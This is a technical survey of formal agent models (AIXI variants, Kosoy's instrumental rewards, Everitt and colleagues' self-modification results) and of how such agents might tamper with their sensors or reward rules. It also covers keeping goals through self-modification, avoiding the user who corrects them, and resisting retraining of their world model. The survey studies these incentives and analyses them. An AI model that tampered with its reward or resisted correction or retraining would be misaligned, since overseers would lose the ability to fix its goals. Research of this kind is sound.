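Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* keeps AIXI's whole mixture instead of selecting one model. Everything that happens depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so Mennen makes these two the inputs of the utility function:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} u(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

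In the original AIXI rule, the sum of rewards is outside the sum over programs, so all programs that print the same percepts receive the same score. Mennen moves the score inside the sum over programs, so it can differ between such programs. Suppose one program simulates a board with a real checkmate, and another simulates an unfinished game with a photograph of a checkmate in front of the camera. The two may print identical images, but $u$ can give 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The agent does not have to infer hidden states within a program, because each program is deterministic and goes through only one sequence of states.

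Mennen concludes that this agent would not wirehead, because a false image cannot improve the score of a program in which the game is still unfinished. This conclusion depends on $u$ being able to detect a checkmate in any program. AIXI's mixture includes programs that store the board as 64 squares, programs that simulate every atom in the room, and programs that draw pictures of a board without representing one anywhere else. Mennen's function has to work on all of them, whereas Hibbard's specification has to match something in a single learned model.

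The formal requirements are milder. As in Wyeth and Hutter's later work, $u$ must be bounded and, if the agent lives forever, continuous, here in the sequence of actions. If a designer rejects continuity, the agent can start by choosing a policy whose expected utility is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value, and then follow it forever.

### Rewards the agent never perceives

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) studies whether an agent can learn to get high reward when it never directly perceives that reward. Kosoy measures success by regret, the difference between the reward the agent can expect and the reward it could expect if it had known the true environment from the start.

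Regret can remain high if the reward depends on arbitrary hidden states. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which action is which and receives the same observation in both states. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it can expect only 0.5 per step however long it runs, while an informed agent would get 1 at every step after the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected totals are 50 for the uninformed agent and 99.5 for the informed one.

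The agent could treat the expected value of the hidden reward, given its history, as a perceived reward. This is essentially Hibbard's average, taken over all hypotheses instead of one. This substitution leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so it doesn't affect an agent like AIXI that only maximises expected utility. But it hides the regret. In the example, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so even an informed agent would appear to gain nothing.

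Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to observable consequences instead of labels in a model. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future observation under every possible course of action. Two hidden states that no experiment could distinguish are therefore the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function $R$ assigns a number to each instrumental state. It has to be continuous, and it has to satisfy

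$$R\bigl(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta'\bigr) = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta')$$

for any two instrumental states $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and any probability $p$. The agent cannot distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the two states, so both must have the same expected reward.

Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to one based on experiments. For every instrumental reward function there is a policy $\pi$ that is certain to stop eventually, and a bounded score $r$ for the history it produces, such that

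$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^{\pi}}\,[\, r(h) \,].$$

Here $\mu$ is the instrumental state when the experiment begins, and $\mu^{\pi}$ is the distribution of histories when the agent follows $\pi$ from there. So the agent could get an unbiased estimate of its current reward at any time, but it doesn't have to. Kosoy imagines an agent that uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but opening the shutter makes the machinery ruin the paperclips. The agent therefore has to open it occasionally while learning and otherwise keep it closed.

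The regret bound covers a simpler setting in which the agent sees the full state but may not know what it means. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see the metal, but does not know which is heavier until it tests them. For a suitable learning policy, as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret per step is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})\; D\; (1-\gamma)\,\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

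Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of an experiment, $D$ measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and $\tau$ measures how much the agent's starting state can affect its total reward. The bound tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent does almost as well as an informed one. Dividing $1-\gamma$ by a thousand reduces the bound by somewhat less than a factor of ten. The corresponding bound for perceived rewards has a square root and shrinks faster. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* obtains the result with an agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. Between these episodes, the agent runs an experiment to estimate the reward.

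The proof requires that experiments have a limited expected duration and that no mistake permanently reduces what the agent can earn. Kosoy leaves for later work a bound for environments with hidden states and a way to turn a goal that refers to the states of one particular model, such as positions on a chessboard, into an instrumental reward function.

The definition gives limited protection against a delusion box because it depends only on what the agent could observe. If the robot can switch the box off, the experiment can start with switching it off and then examining the board. But if the box is permanent and answers every later test exactly as a real checkmate would, the robot is in the same instrumental state as after a real win, so it must receive the same reward. Hibbard's and Mennen's functions can distinguish the two cases because they refer to the internal states of a model or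 program, which no observation can fully check.

A reward function that also depends on the past could penalise the robot for installing the box. Kosoy calls such functions semi-instrumental and notes that, for any policy and prior, at least one of them makes that policy optimal. They therefore have the same weakness as unrestricted utility functions over histories.

The agent's own death raises a similar problem. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same special observation forever after it dies, all deaths are the same instrumental state. The robot's reward then can't depend on whether the person survived, so the robot has no reason to prefer a death that saves them.

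### A universal agent without a world model

All three constructions need an agent that predicts its observations. Until recently, every established optimal universal agent did so. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which predicts only its own future rewards. For each available action, AIQI estimates the discounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of future steps. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally a random one. It learns from the sums it received after earlier actions, using a weighted mixture of possible predictors. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of optimal behaviour if its settings suit that margin and its mixture contains the correct predictor.

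AIQI has neither an environment program for Mennen's utility function to score nor hidden states for Hibbard's to average over. Some of its predictors might simulate a chessboard, but the agent uses only their predictions of reward. AIQI also does not represent the probabilities of future observations that make up Kosoy's instrumental states. It could perform a fixed experiment and treat the result as a reward, but that reward would be a function of its history.

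A designer could add a separate world model to compute Hibbard's $u(h)$ and send the result to AIQI as a reward. AIQI would then learn from the numbers this model actually produced, so Curt Welch's objection to Dewey's proposal would apply to this design.

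## Does a utility over the model stay tied to the world?

A utility function that scores the states of a model can still reward tampering, because a good model includes the agent's own sensors. The chess robot's model includes the position on the board, the camera, its lens and any photograph in front of it. Whether the robot gains by holding up a photograph depends on which of these its utility function scores.

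### Utility that ignores the sensors

In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter split the state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, which includes the board and the rest of the world, and the condition of the agent's sensors, $d$. They call a utility function inner-state-based if its score doesn't depend on $d$. The expected utility of an action is then

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s,\, d} P(\check s, d \mid a)\, u(\check s) = \sum_{\check s} P(\check s \mid a)\, u(\check s).$$

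If two actions lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities, they have the same value, even if one of them also makes every sensor register a win. The robot therefore gains nothing by deceiving itself.

The agent gains nothing by keeping its sensors intact, because the theorem covers a single action and the agent has no use for them afterward. Hibbard considers model-based utility functions different in spirit from inner-state-based ones, but Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument applies to both.

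The theorem fails if the function reads the sensors. Let $u^*$ be the judge's own standard and define

$$u_{\text{copy}}(\check s, d) = d\bigl(u^*(\check s)\bigr).$$

This is a function of the state, but its value is the number the agent receives after any tampering. If $d$ turns every number into 1, the utility is 1 whether or not the robot has won. A designer could choose such a function by accident. A learned model might store both the position on the board and the position in the latest image. The two agree as long as the camera works, so a test on ordinary games would not show which one the function reads.

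Everitt and Hutter also prove an approximate version. If changing $d$ never alters the utility by more than $\varepsilon$, the value of any action is within $\varepsilon$ of what it would be with untouched sensors. The robot would then give up at most $\varepsilon$ of expected utility on the board in order to tamper. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it might still tamper if doing so lowered its chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.69, but not if it lowered it to 0.68.

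If the state is a long string of bits, they suggest keeping $\varepsilon$ small with a utility function that applies the same test to every short stretch of the string and adds up the results. This would suit a goal such as making people happy, where each place with a happy person counts equally. The string must have roughly the same layout as the world, and the delusion box must occupy only a small part of it. The method does not suit chess, because only one small region matters. Even for a suitable goal, the box may account for a tiny share of the total score but a large share of what the agent can change.

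### Reward computed from beliefs

An agent can only infer the inner state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore examines reward functions that take the agent's belief state as input. A belief state summarises the history for prediction. It might be a probability for each hidden state, or the internal state of a neural network.

The paper analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to a diamond. If every path from the variable to a diamond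 passes through another of the agent's decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make that variable more informative. A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

When the reward depends on observations, a path runs from the action through the condition of the sensors and the observation to the reward. Belief-based reward adds a step to this path without breaking it:

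$$\text{action} \to \text{sensors} \to \text{observation} \to \text{belief} \to \text{reward}.$$

We therefore cannot rule out tampering from the diagram alone. The argument for belief-based reward is the same as for Hibbard's design. A robot that knows it has taped a picture to its camera need not mistake the picture for the board.

The paper's grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates this. The agent can tape up to four false diamonds to its camera. They move with the agent, but trying to add a fifth removes them all. A model trained to predict observations must predict what the agent will see once its view is clear again, so training favors a model that keeps track of the real diamond. The agent starts with a clear view and can find out where that diamond is. A reward function can then count the diamonds that the agent believes are in the goal area, and the false ones don't increase the reward.

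This solution works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. For example, one model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that depends only on the first number would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, which could give the agent a reason to care which model it uses later.

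The second condition is that observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task. If the false diamonds could never come off, an agent that had covered its whole view with them would never see the real one again. A model trained only to predict observations could then stop representing the real diamond without its predictions getting worse.

### When the model's concepts change

The first condition is hard to meet because the designer has to find the intended object in a model that nobody designed. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but if its map labels a highway as the destination, it will put the pizza down in traffic.

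Even a correct match may not last, because the agent may adopt a better model with no counterpart to what its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal refers to percepts, which all its models share. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy for the changes people want.

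De Blanc instead translates the utility function. A translation $\varphi$ gives each state $s'$ of the new model a probability distribution over the states $s$ of the old one, and the new utility is the average

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_{s} \varphi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

A program searches for $\varphi$ and a translation in the other direction, so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. Corresponding states should produce similar observations, and the same action should lead to corresponding results. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

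In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, then learns there are five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

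| New cell | Old cell | Utility: right end | Utility: third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as one would expect, partly because the right end looks different from every other cell. With the second goal, the agent would go to the fourth of the five cells. The old third cell was third from the left and second from the right, and the translation keeps its position counting from the right, although nothing in the goal favours counting from that end.

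De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

Matching observations can bring back the incentive to tamper. Suppose the chess robot's old model has two states, checkmate and no checkmate, and the image is correct 99 per cent of the time in both. The new model adds a state in which the game is unfinished but a photograph of a checkmate covers the lens, so the image always shows a checkmate. Translating this state as "checkmate" gives an observation mismatch of $-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.01$ bits, while translating it as "no checkmate" gives $-\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.6$ bits. This part of the criterion therefore favours counting the photograph as a win. The part that compares the results of actions may favour the other translation, because the robot can remove the photograph and continue the game.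 But the method has no rule that gives the state of the board priority over the image.

### Concepts that different models share

Some concepts are easier to carry over. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. The paper assumes that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the value of either agent's variable, a condition it calls mediation.

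The first agent's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda$ is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's variable, whatever that variable is, if and only if $\Lambda$ is a natural latent.

Redundancy is sufficient because anything that can be determined from either observation alone is information they share, and the second agent's variable contains all the information they share. It is necessary because the second agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its hidden variable, so $\Lambda$ has to be a function of each. If the conditions hold with small errors, the second agent's variable leaves only a little uncertainty about $\Lambda$.

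For example, the temperature of a gas can be measured from any sizeable portion of it, and distant portions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal if its utility function referred to temperature in this sense rather than to moving atoms, as long as the quantum model explained the same measurements.

The theorem guarantees a translation between models, but not that the concept refers to the right thing. Suppose two cameras film the chessboard. While both work, the position is roughly a natural latent of their images, because either image reveals it. If the robot fed both cameras the same false image, the false position would be what both images revealed and what explained their agreement.

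Natural latents do not always exist, and when they do, someone still has to work out which variable in the model corresponds to the concept. It is also an open problem whether an approximate natural latent involving randomness implies the existence of a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell's post about the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, announced a proof, but an update withdrew it because of a fatal flaw. Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation is a different formal theory with a similar aim. According to *elementary condensation*, it implies that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on its concepts.

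### Reading concepts from trained networks

Researchers often look for concepts in neural networks with probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. According to *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), probes can often detect whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. But the paper also cites doubts about whether methods that use no labelled examples find what the model knows or only its most salient feature. In the chess robot, that feature might be the image rather than the board.

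A probe may also stop working as the network learns. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. Realigning them restored access to what the network stored, but could not ensure that the network stored the right information. *Capsule Lens* (2026) found much smaller changes over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In the layer it plotted, the directions for individual concepts turned by about 11 to 15 degrees (a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033). The two studies used different methods and training lengths, so they do not establish a general rate of drift, but they suggest that a utility function that relies on a probe needs regular checks while the model is still learning.

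An agent can earn high reward with an inaccurate model of how its world changes, so task performance is not a sufficient check on the model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) decoded positions and velocities from the internal states of learned world models, and found that the reward agents earned and the consistency of the models' internal predictions measured different things. The networks that choose actions and estimate values may compensate for the model's errors.

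A planning agent also applies its utility function to predicted states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound in which small errors in each predicted step cause an error in total reward that can grow with the square of the planning horizon. Errors in the reward function add up only linearly. Planning ten times as far ahead could therefore multiply the error from predictions by about a hundred and the error from the reward function by ten.

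The agent's search for the best plan can make this worse by selecting plans that look good only because of the model's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. For a weaker definition of exploitation, it derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid the problem. A utility function that completely ignores the sensors does not prevent exploitation, because the robot can leave the camera alone and still pursue a checkmate that exists only in its predictions.

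### How much false reporting a learned measure tolerates

If a measure of success is learned, its training data can contain false reports. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, calculates how many false reports such a measure can tolerate in a small simulated world. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child.

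People in this world ask for water. A network has two steps to bring it, but can earn reward from its own task instead. A separate measure $g$ gives each available action a value between 0 and 1. The network may choose only actions valued at ½ or more, or the highest-valued actions if none reaches ½. The measure learns from labels based on what happens to the person: 1 for no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoned water.

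Now suppose that a fraction $f$ of the training weight comes from reports that give the label $\lambda$ whatever happened. For an action with the correct label $\ell$, the measure converges to

$$g = (1-f)\,\ell + f\lambda.$$

A harmful action reaches the threshold of ½ in the limit if $\lambda > \ell$ and

$$f \ge \frac{\tfrac12 - \ell}{\lambda - \ell}.$$

If the reports are always favourable ($\lambda = 1$), the limit is $0.3/0.8 = 3/8$ for a missed request and ½ for poisoning. The tolerated share of false reports is therefore smaller for mild harm than for severe harm.

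The theorem assumes a table with a separate value for each pair of situation and action, fixed training weights, suitable step sizes, repeated updates of every relevant pair, and correct labels based on people's states. A trained neural network reproduced the thresholds to within 0.003, but the theorem does not cover networks in general. Balogh constructed one whose output was stuck at 0.4185, the average label. In another test, with a table of 27 values, the restrictions on the network's choices remained correct for all 1,500 updates when $f$ was 0.35 but failed after 27 updates when $f$ was 0.40.

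Balogh then added an action that concealed harm. In one version the action falsified the report, and in another it removed the waiting person from view. With a measure trained on reports, the network in the first version used this action at almost every step. It caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable rate, while the reported rate was zero. With a measure based on people's states, harm stayed at the unavoidable level in both versions, because a request that disappears without being met counts as missed under the rules. If the network could fake the water delivery itself, a measure based on observed states would not detect it, a limit much like that of Kosoy's permanent delusion box.

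Balogh also lets the network's internal representation change, provided that a new readout with limited weights can still recover every required judgement by a fixed margin. In a test with 48 such judgements, the training was designed to make the network represent harmful and harmless speech more similarly. All 48 judgements stayed correct with this condition, while as many as 18 were wrong at once without it. In one run, however, enforcing the condition meant rejecting 72 of 120 proposed updates outright.

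The rule protects only the distinctions that the designer has listed. Balogh's 27 categories do not include how much water is left. If two doses remain, giving one to the wrong person still leaves enough for the person who asked, but if only one remains, that person's request cannot be met. The categories do not distinguish these cases, so the measure permits the harmful action.

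## Will the agent preserve its utility function and its model?

A utility function that scores the right states helps only as long as the agent keeps it. An agent with access to its own code could replace the function with one that is easier to satisfy. Dewey argued that a utility maximiser would gain nothing from such a replacement, because it judges every future by its current function. Whether this holds depends on how the agent values what it will do after the change.

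### Three ways to value a future self

Everitt and colleagues study this question with their chess agent, which plays through a text interface and can exploit a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In their model, each action has two parts, $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$. The first is an ordinary move, and the second is the utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can install any function at any time, and it keeps its current one by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$.

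An agent could value its future in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Bigr] \\
\text{ignorant:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Bigr] \\
\text{realistic:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Bigr]
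\end{aligned}$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of moves and percepts up to step $k$. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two always use the present function $u_t$. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}$ is the expectation if the agent's present policy chooses all later moves, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}$ is the expectation if each later move comes from the policy the agent has at that step.

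Suppose the chess agent has two moves left and does not discount future utility. Its utility is 1 when a move wins the game and 0 otherwise. The first move cannot win, but the second wins with probability 0.7 if the agent plays well. Along with its first move, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. All moves are equally good under that function, so assume the changed agent moves at random and wins with probability 0.1.

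| Agent | Keep the function | Install "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at both steps, so it installs the new function. The ignorant agent expects to play well either way, so it is indifferent. Only the realistic agent foresees that it would play worse and counts this as a loss.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent that always installs the new function reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible. The same holds for a version that correctly predicts its changed behaviour, so this prediction does not help an agent that scores the future with the wrong function. The proof does not determine whether the agent would care only about survival after the change, like Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, or would not mind being shut down.

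For an ignorant agent, self-modification never changes the value of a policy, so an optimal policy may include any modification at any time. The danger is that the agent modifies itself by accident, as when a robot damages its own circuits because it has no reason to avoid doing so. Agents designed as if they were separate from their environment are typically ignorant. AIXI's formula fits this description because each maximum in it assumes that the agent will still choose by the same standard at that step.

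The theorem about realistic agents concerns an agent whose first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic measure. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy it has at step $t$, after any modifications, and let $Q_1$ be the realistic value of an action according to the original utility function. Then for every $t$ and every sequence of percepts,

$$Q_1\bigl(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\bigr) = Q_1\bigl(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\bigr).$$

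The later policy's choices are therefore as good, by the original standard, as the original policy's would have been. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is still choosing optimally and considers a successor that would act badly after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, installing this successor would lower its current expected utility, so it chooses another.

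The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The designer therefore doesn't need to penalise self-modification, which would be hard to do without also discouraging useful changes. The theorem covers only histories that the agent can reach. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the program that displays the chessboard, because that changes the input to the utility function and not the function itself.

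Another condition is that the environment does not react to the modification. Suppose an opponent who can read the agent's code promises to resign if the agent installs the function that always returns 1. Keeping the old function is worth 0.7 and replacing it is worth 1, so even a realistic agent would replace it.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard had already proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In this version, a policy $\pi$ maps each history to a pair $\langle a', \pi' \rangle$, the next action and the policy to use afterwards. Its value is

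$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', h a'), \qquad v(\pi, h a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid h a)\, v(\pi, h a o).$$

The agent $\pi^*$ always chooses the pair with the highest value. If several pairs tie, it prefers one that keeps $\pi^*$. Hibbard proves by contradiction that it never changes its policy:

1. Suppose that after some history $h$, the agent switches to another policy $\pi'$ and takes action $a'$. It switches only for a strict gain, so $v(\pi', h a') > v(\pi^*, h a')$.
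2. Both values average over the same observations with the same probabilities. After at least one observation $o$, therefore, $\pi'$ must be worth more than $\pi^*$.
3. At the history $h' = h a' o$, both values include the same $u(h')$. The difference must come from what the policies choose next, so $\pi'$ chooses a more valuable pair than $\pi^*$ does.
4. But $\pi^*$ chooses the most valuable pair by definition, which is a contradiction.

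The same $u$ appears throughout, so the agent treats a new utility function only as a change in its behavior and judges that change by the old function. The proof works for any utility function over histories, not just model-based ones.

The proof also assumes that the discount factor $\gamma$ is constant and that the environment cannot read or rewrite the agent's program. The first assumption excludes agents like the one Lattimore and Hutter describe, which keeps postponing its reward. If that agent could foresee its delays, it would have a reason to install a successor that collects the reward at the next step.

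Everitt and colleagues remove the rule about ties. Their theorem shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, whereas Hibbard shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself. They point out that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification and avoid it only because the rule breaks ties in favour of no change.

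Both results support an informal argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues it, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes goal preservation as an aim commonly proposed as useful for a very wide range of other goals.

### When the agent does not choose perfectly

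Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee weakens if the agent is only nearly optimal. They consider an agent whose initial choice may fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$. If it can modify itself, the expected future value it loses at step $t$, compared with its original policy, is at most

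$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The bound grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ reduces the value at the start by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so an agent that tolerates a present loss of $\varepsilon$ also tolerates a much larger one later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most an agent can earn is 100. An agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ might install a successor that plays perfectly for 917 steps and then earns nothing, because this reduces the value at the start by slightly less than 0.01. If the agent could not modify itself, the bound would stay at $\varepsilon$.

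Other imperfections don't compound in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but every score in its utility function may be wrong by up to 0.001, it loses at most $2 \times 0.001/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$ however long it runs. The loss from errors in its beliefs or its discount factor is also bounded. Such an agent still chooses the best successor by its own standard, so its errors don't grow.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that typical agents will deteriorate this badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. But setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the earlier theorem about realistic agents, so the theorem's guarantee depends on perfect optimisation.

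Checking each modification before making it does not fully solve the problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that accept a modification only after verifying that it is an improvement. It uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions to show that a better measure of improvement cannot close every gap between the measured score and the true objective. Closing the gap requires limits on computation, such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals. It also shows that the true score can fall even if the agent never modifies its goal.

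An agent can also keep its goal but lose its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that self-modifications which raise expected utility can make later correction less effective, for example by changing what the agent can represent or how it updates its beliefs.

These limits are hard to study with AIXI-like agents, which have unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as an open question how reflective AIXI, a version designed to be part of its own environment, would treat repeated self-improvement.

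### When the rule behind the reward changes

A reward maximiser faces a similar choice if it can alter the program that computes its reward. The altered program may then receive accurate information about the world and still send a false reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

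The paper illustrates the problem with another version of its grid of rocks and diamonds. If the goal area contains $D_t$ diamonds and $K_t$ rocks, the reward is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t D_t + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t K_t.$$

The reward is the sum of the diamonds and rocks in the goal area, with each type weighted by a parameter $\theta$ that is either 1 or −1. The agent can flip each $\theta$ by stepping on a particular tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial weights are the wrong way round, and the user corrects them if the agent visits. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the initial and correct weights both give a reward of 0, while setting both weights to 1 gives 2. An optimal reward maximiser therefore sets both to 1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks. Avoiding the user would also count as tampering, because it keeps the faulty weights in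 place.

Schmidhuber proposed a solution for the Gödel machine, which the paper calls current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$, the agent evaluates all future states with the rule in force at that step:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{i > k} R(S_i;\, \theta_i) \qquad\qquad \text{current rule: } \sum_{i > k} R(S_i;\, \theta_k).$$

A later change to $\theta$ can no longer raise the score of a given state. The agent must be able to evaluate the current reward rule in states it has only imagined, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser observes only the rewards it receives.

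*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) tested this on a grid where the reward rule initially rewarded diamonds. The agent could push a word to make the rule reward rocks instead, which were more common. The standard agent learned to change the rule and received more reward. The other agent learned separate predictions for rocks and diamonds and used whichever one the current rule called for. It received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. But if it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to collecting rocks.

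### Resisting correction or ignoring it

Because the rule can change, an agent of this kind may work against its own earlier actions. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes two ways such an agent can plan. One agent, the realistic agent from the 2016 paper, predicts that a new rule would change its behaviour. The other, like the ignorant agent, plans as if it would always follow the present rule.

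| Agent on the grid | What it does to the rule | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets both numbers to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current rule, predicts changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current rule, ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |

The agent that predicts changes protects the faulty rule because, judged by that rule, a future spent collecting diamonds is bad. The paper shows that preserving the rule is the only reason this agent can have to influence it, under three assumptions:

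- The rule is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The rule contains no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which rule is in force at the time.

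The agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions, and it has no reason to influence the rule. It neither resists nor seeks correction, and it does not guard against accidental changes. In the 2016 paper, this indifference was a defect because the initial utility function was assumed to be correct. When the function may be wrong, the indifference lets the user repair it. The choice between the two designs therefore depends on whether accidental changes or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger.

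The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether the agent accounts for changes to its utility function or model, even if the designer didn't intend it. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, may take these changes into account, while Q-learning may ignore them because it learns the value of the best behaviour whether or not the agent follows it.

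### Preserving the world model

The same problem arises with belief-based reward, because a retrained world model may store the same beliefs in a different order. Suppose the chess robot's reward is the first number in its belief state, which is currently the probability of checkmate. It can attack, which gives checkmate with probability 0.9, or retreat, which gives it with probability 0.1. After retraining, the model stores the probability of checkmate second:

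| Plan | Belief state, old model | Belief state, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Retreat | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The reward function still uses the first number, so the retrained robot retreats. A robot that foresees this uses its present model to calculate an expected reward of 0.9 without retraining and 0.1 with it. It would therefore give up almost 0.8 in expected reward to keep the old model, even if the new one predicted the game more accurately. It could also preserve its goal by changing the reward function to use the second number.

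A robot that ignores future changes to its model plans as if it will always use the present one, so it expects 0.9 either way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* concludes that such an agent has no reason to influence its future models if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. The designer must also make the agent assume that its future self will not use later models as information about the world. This robot accepts retraining, but it will still retreat afterwards unless someone updates the reward function to match.

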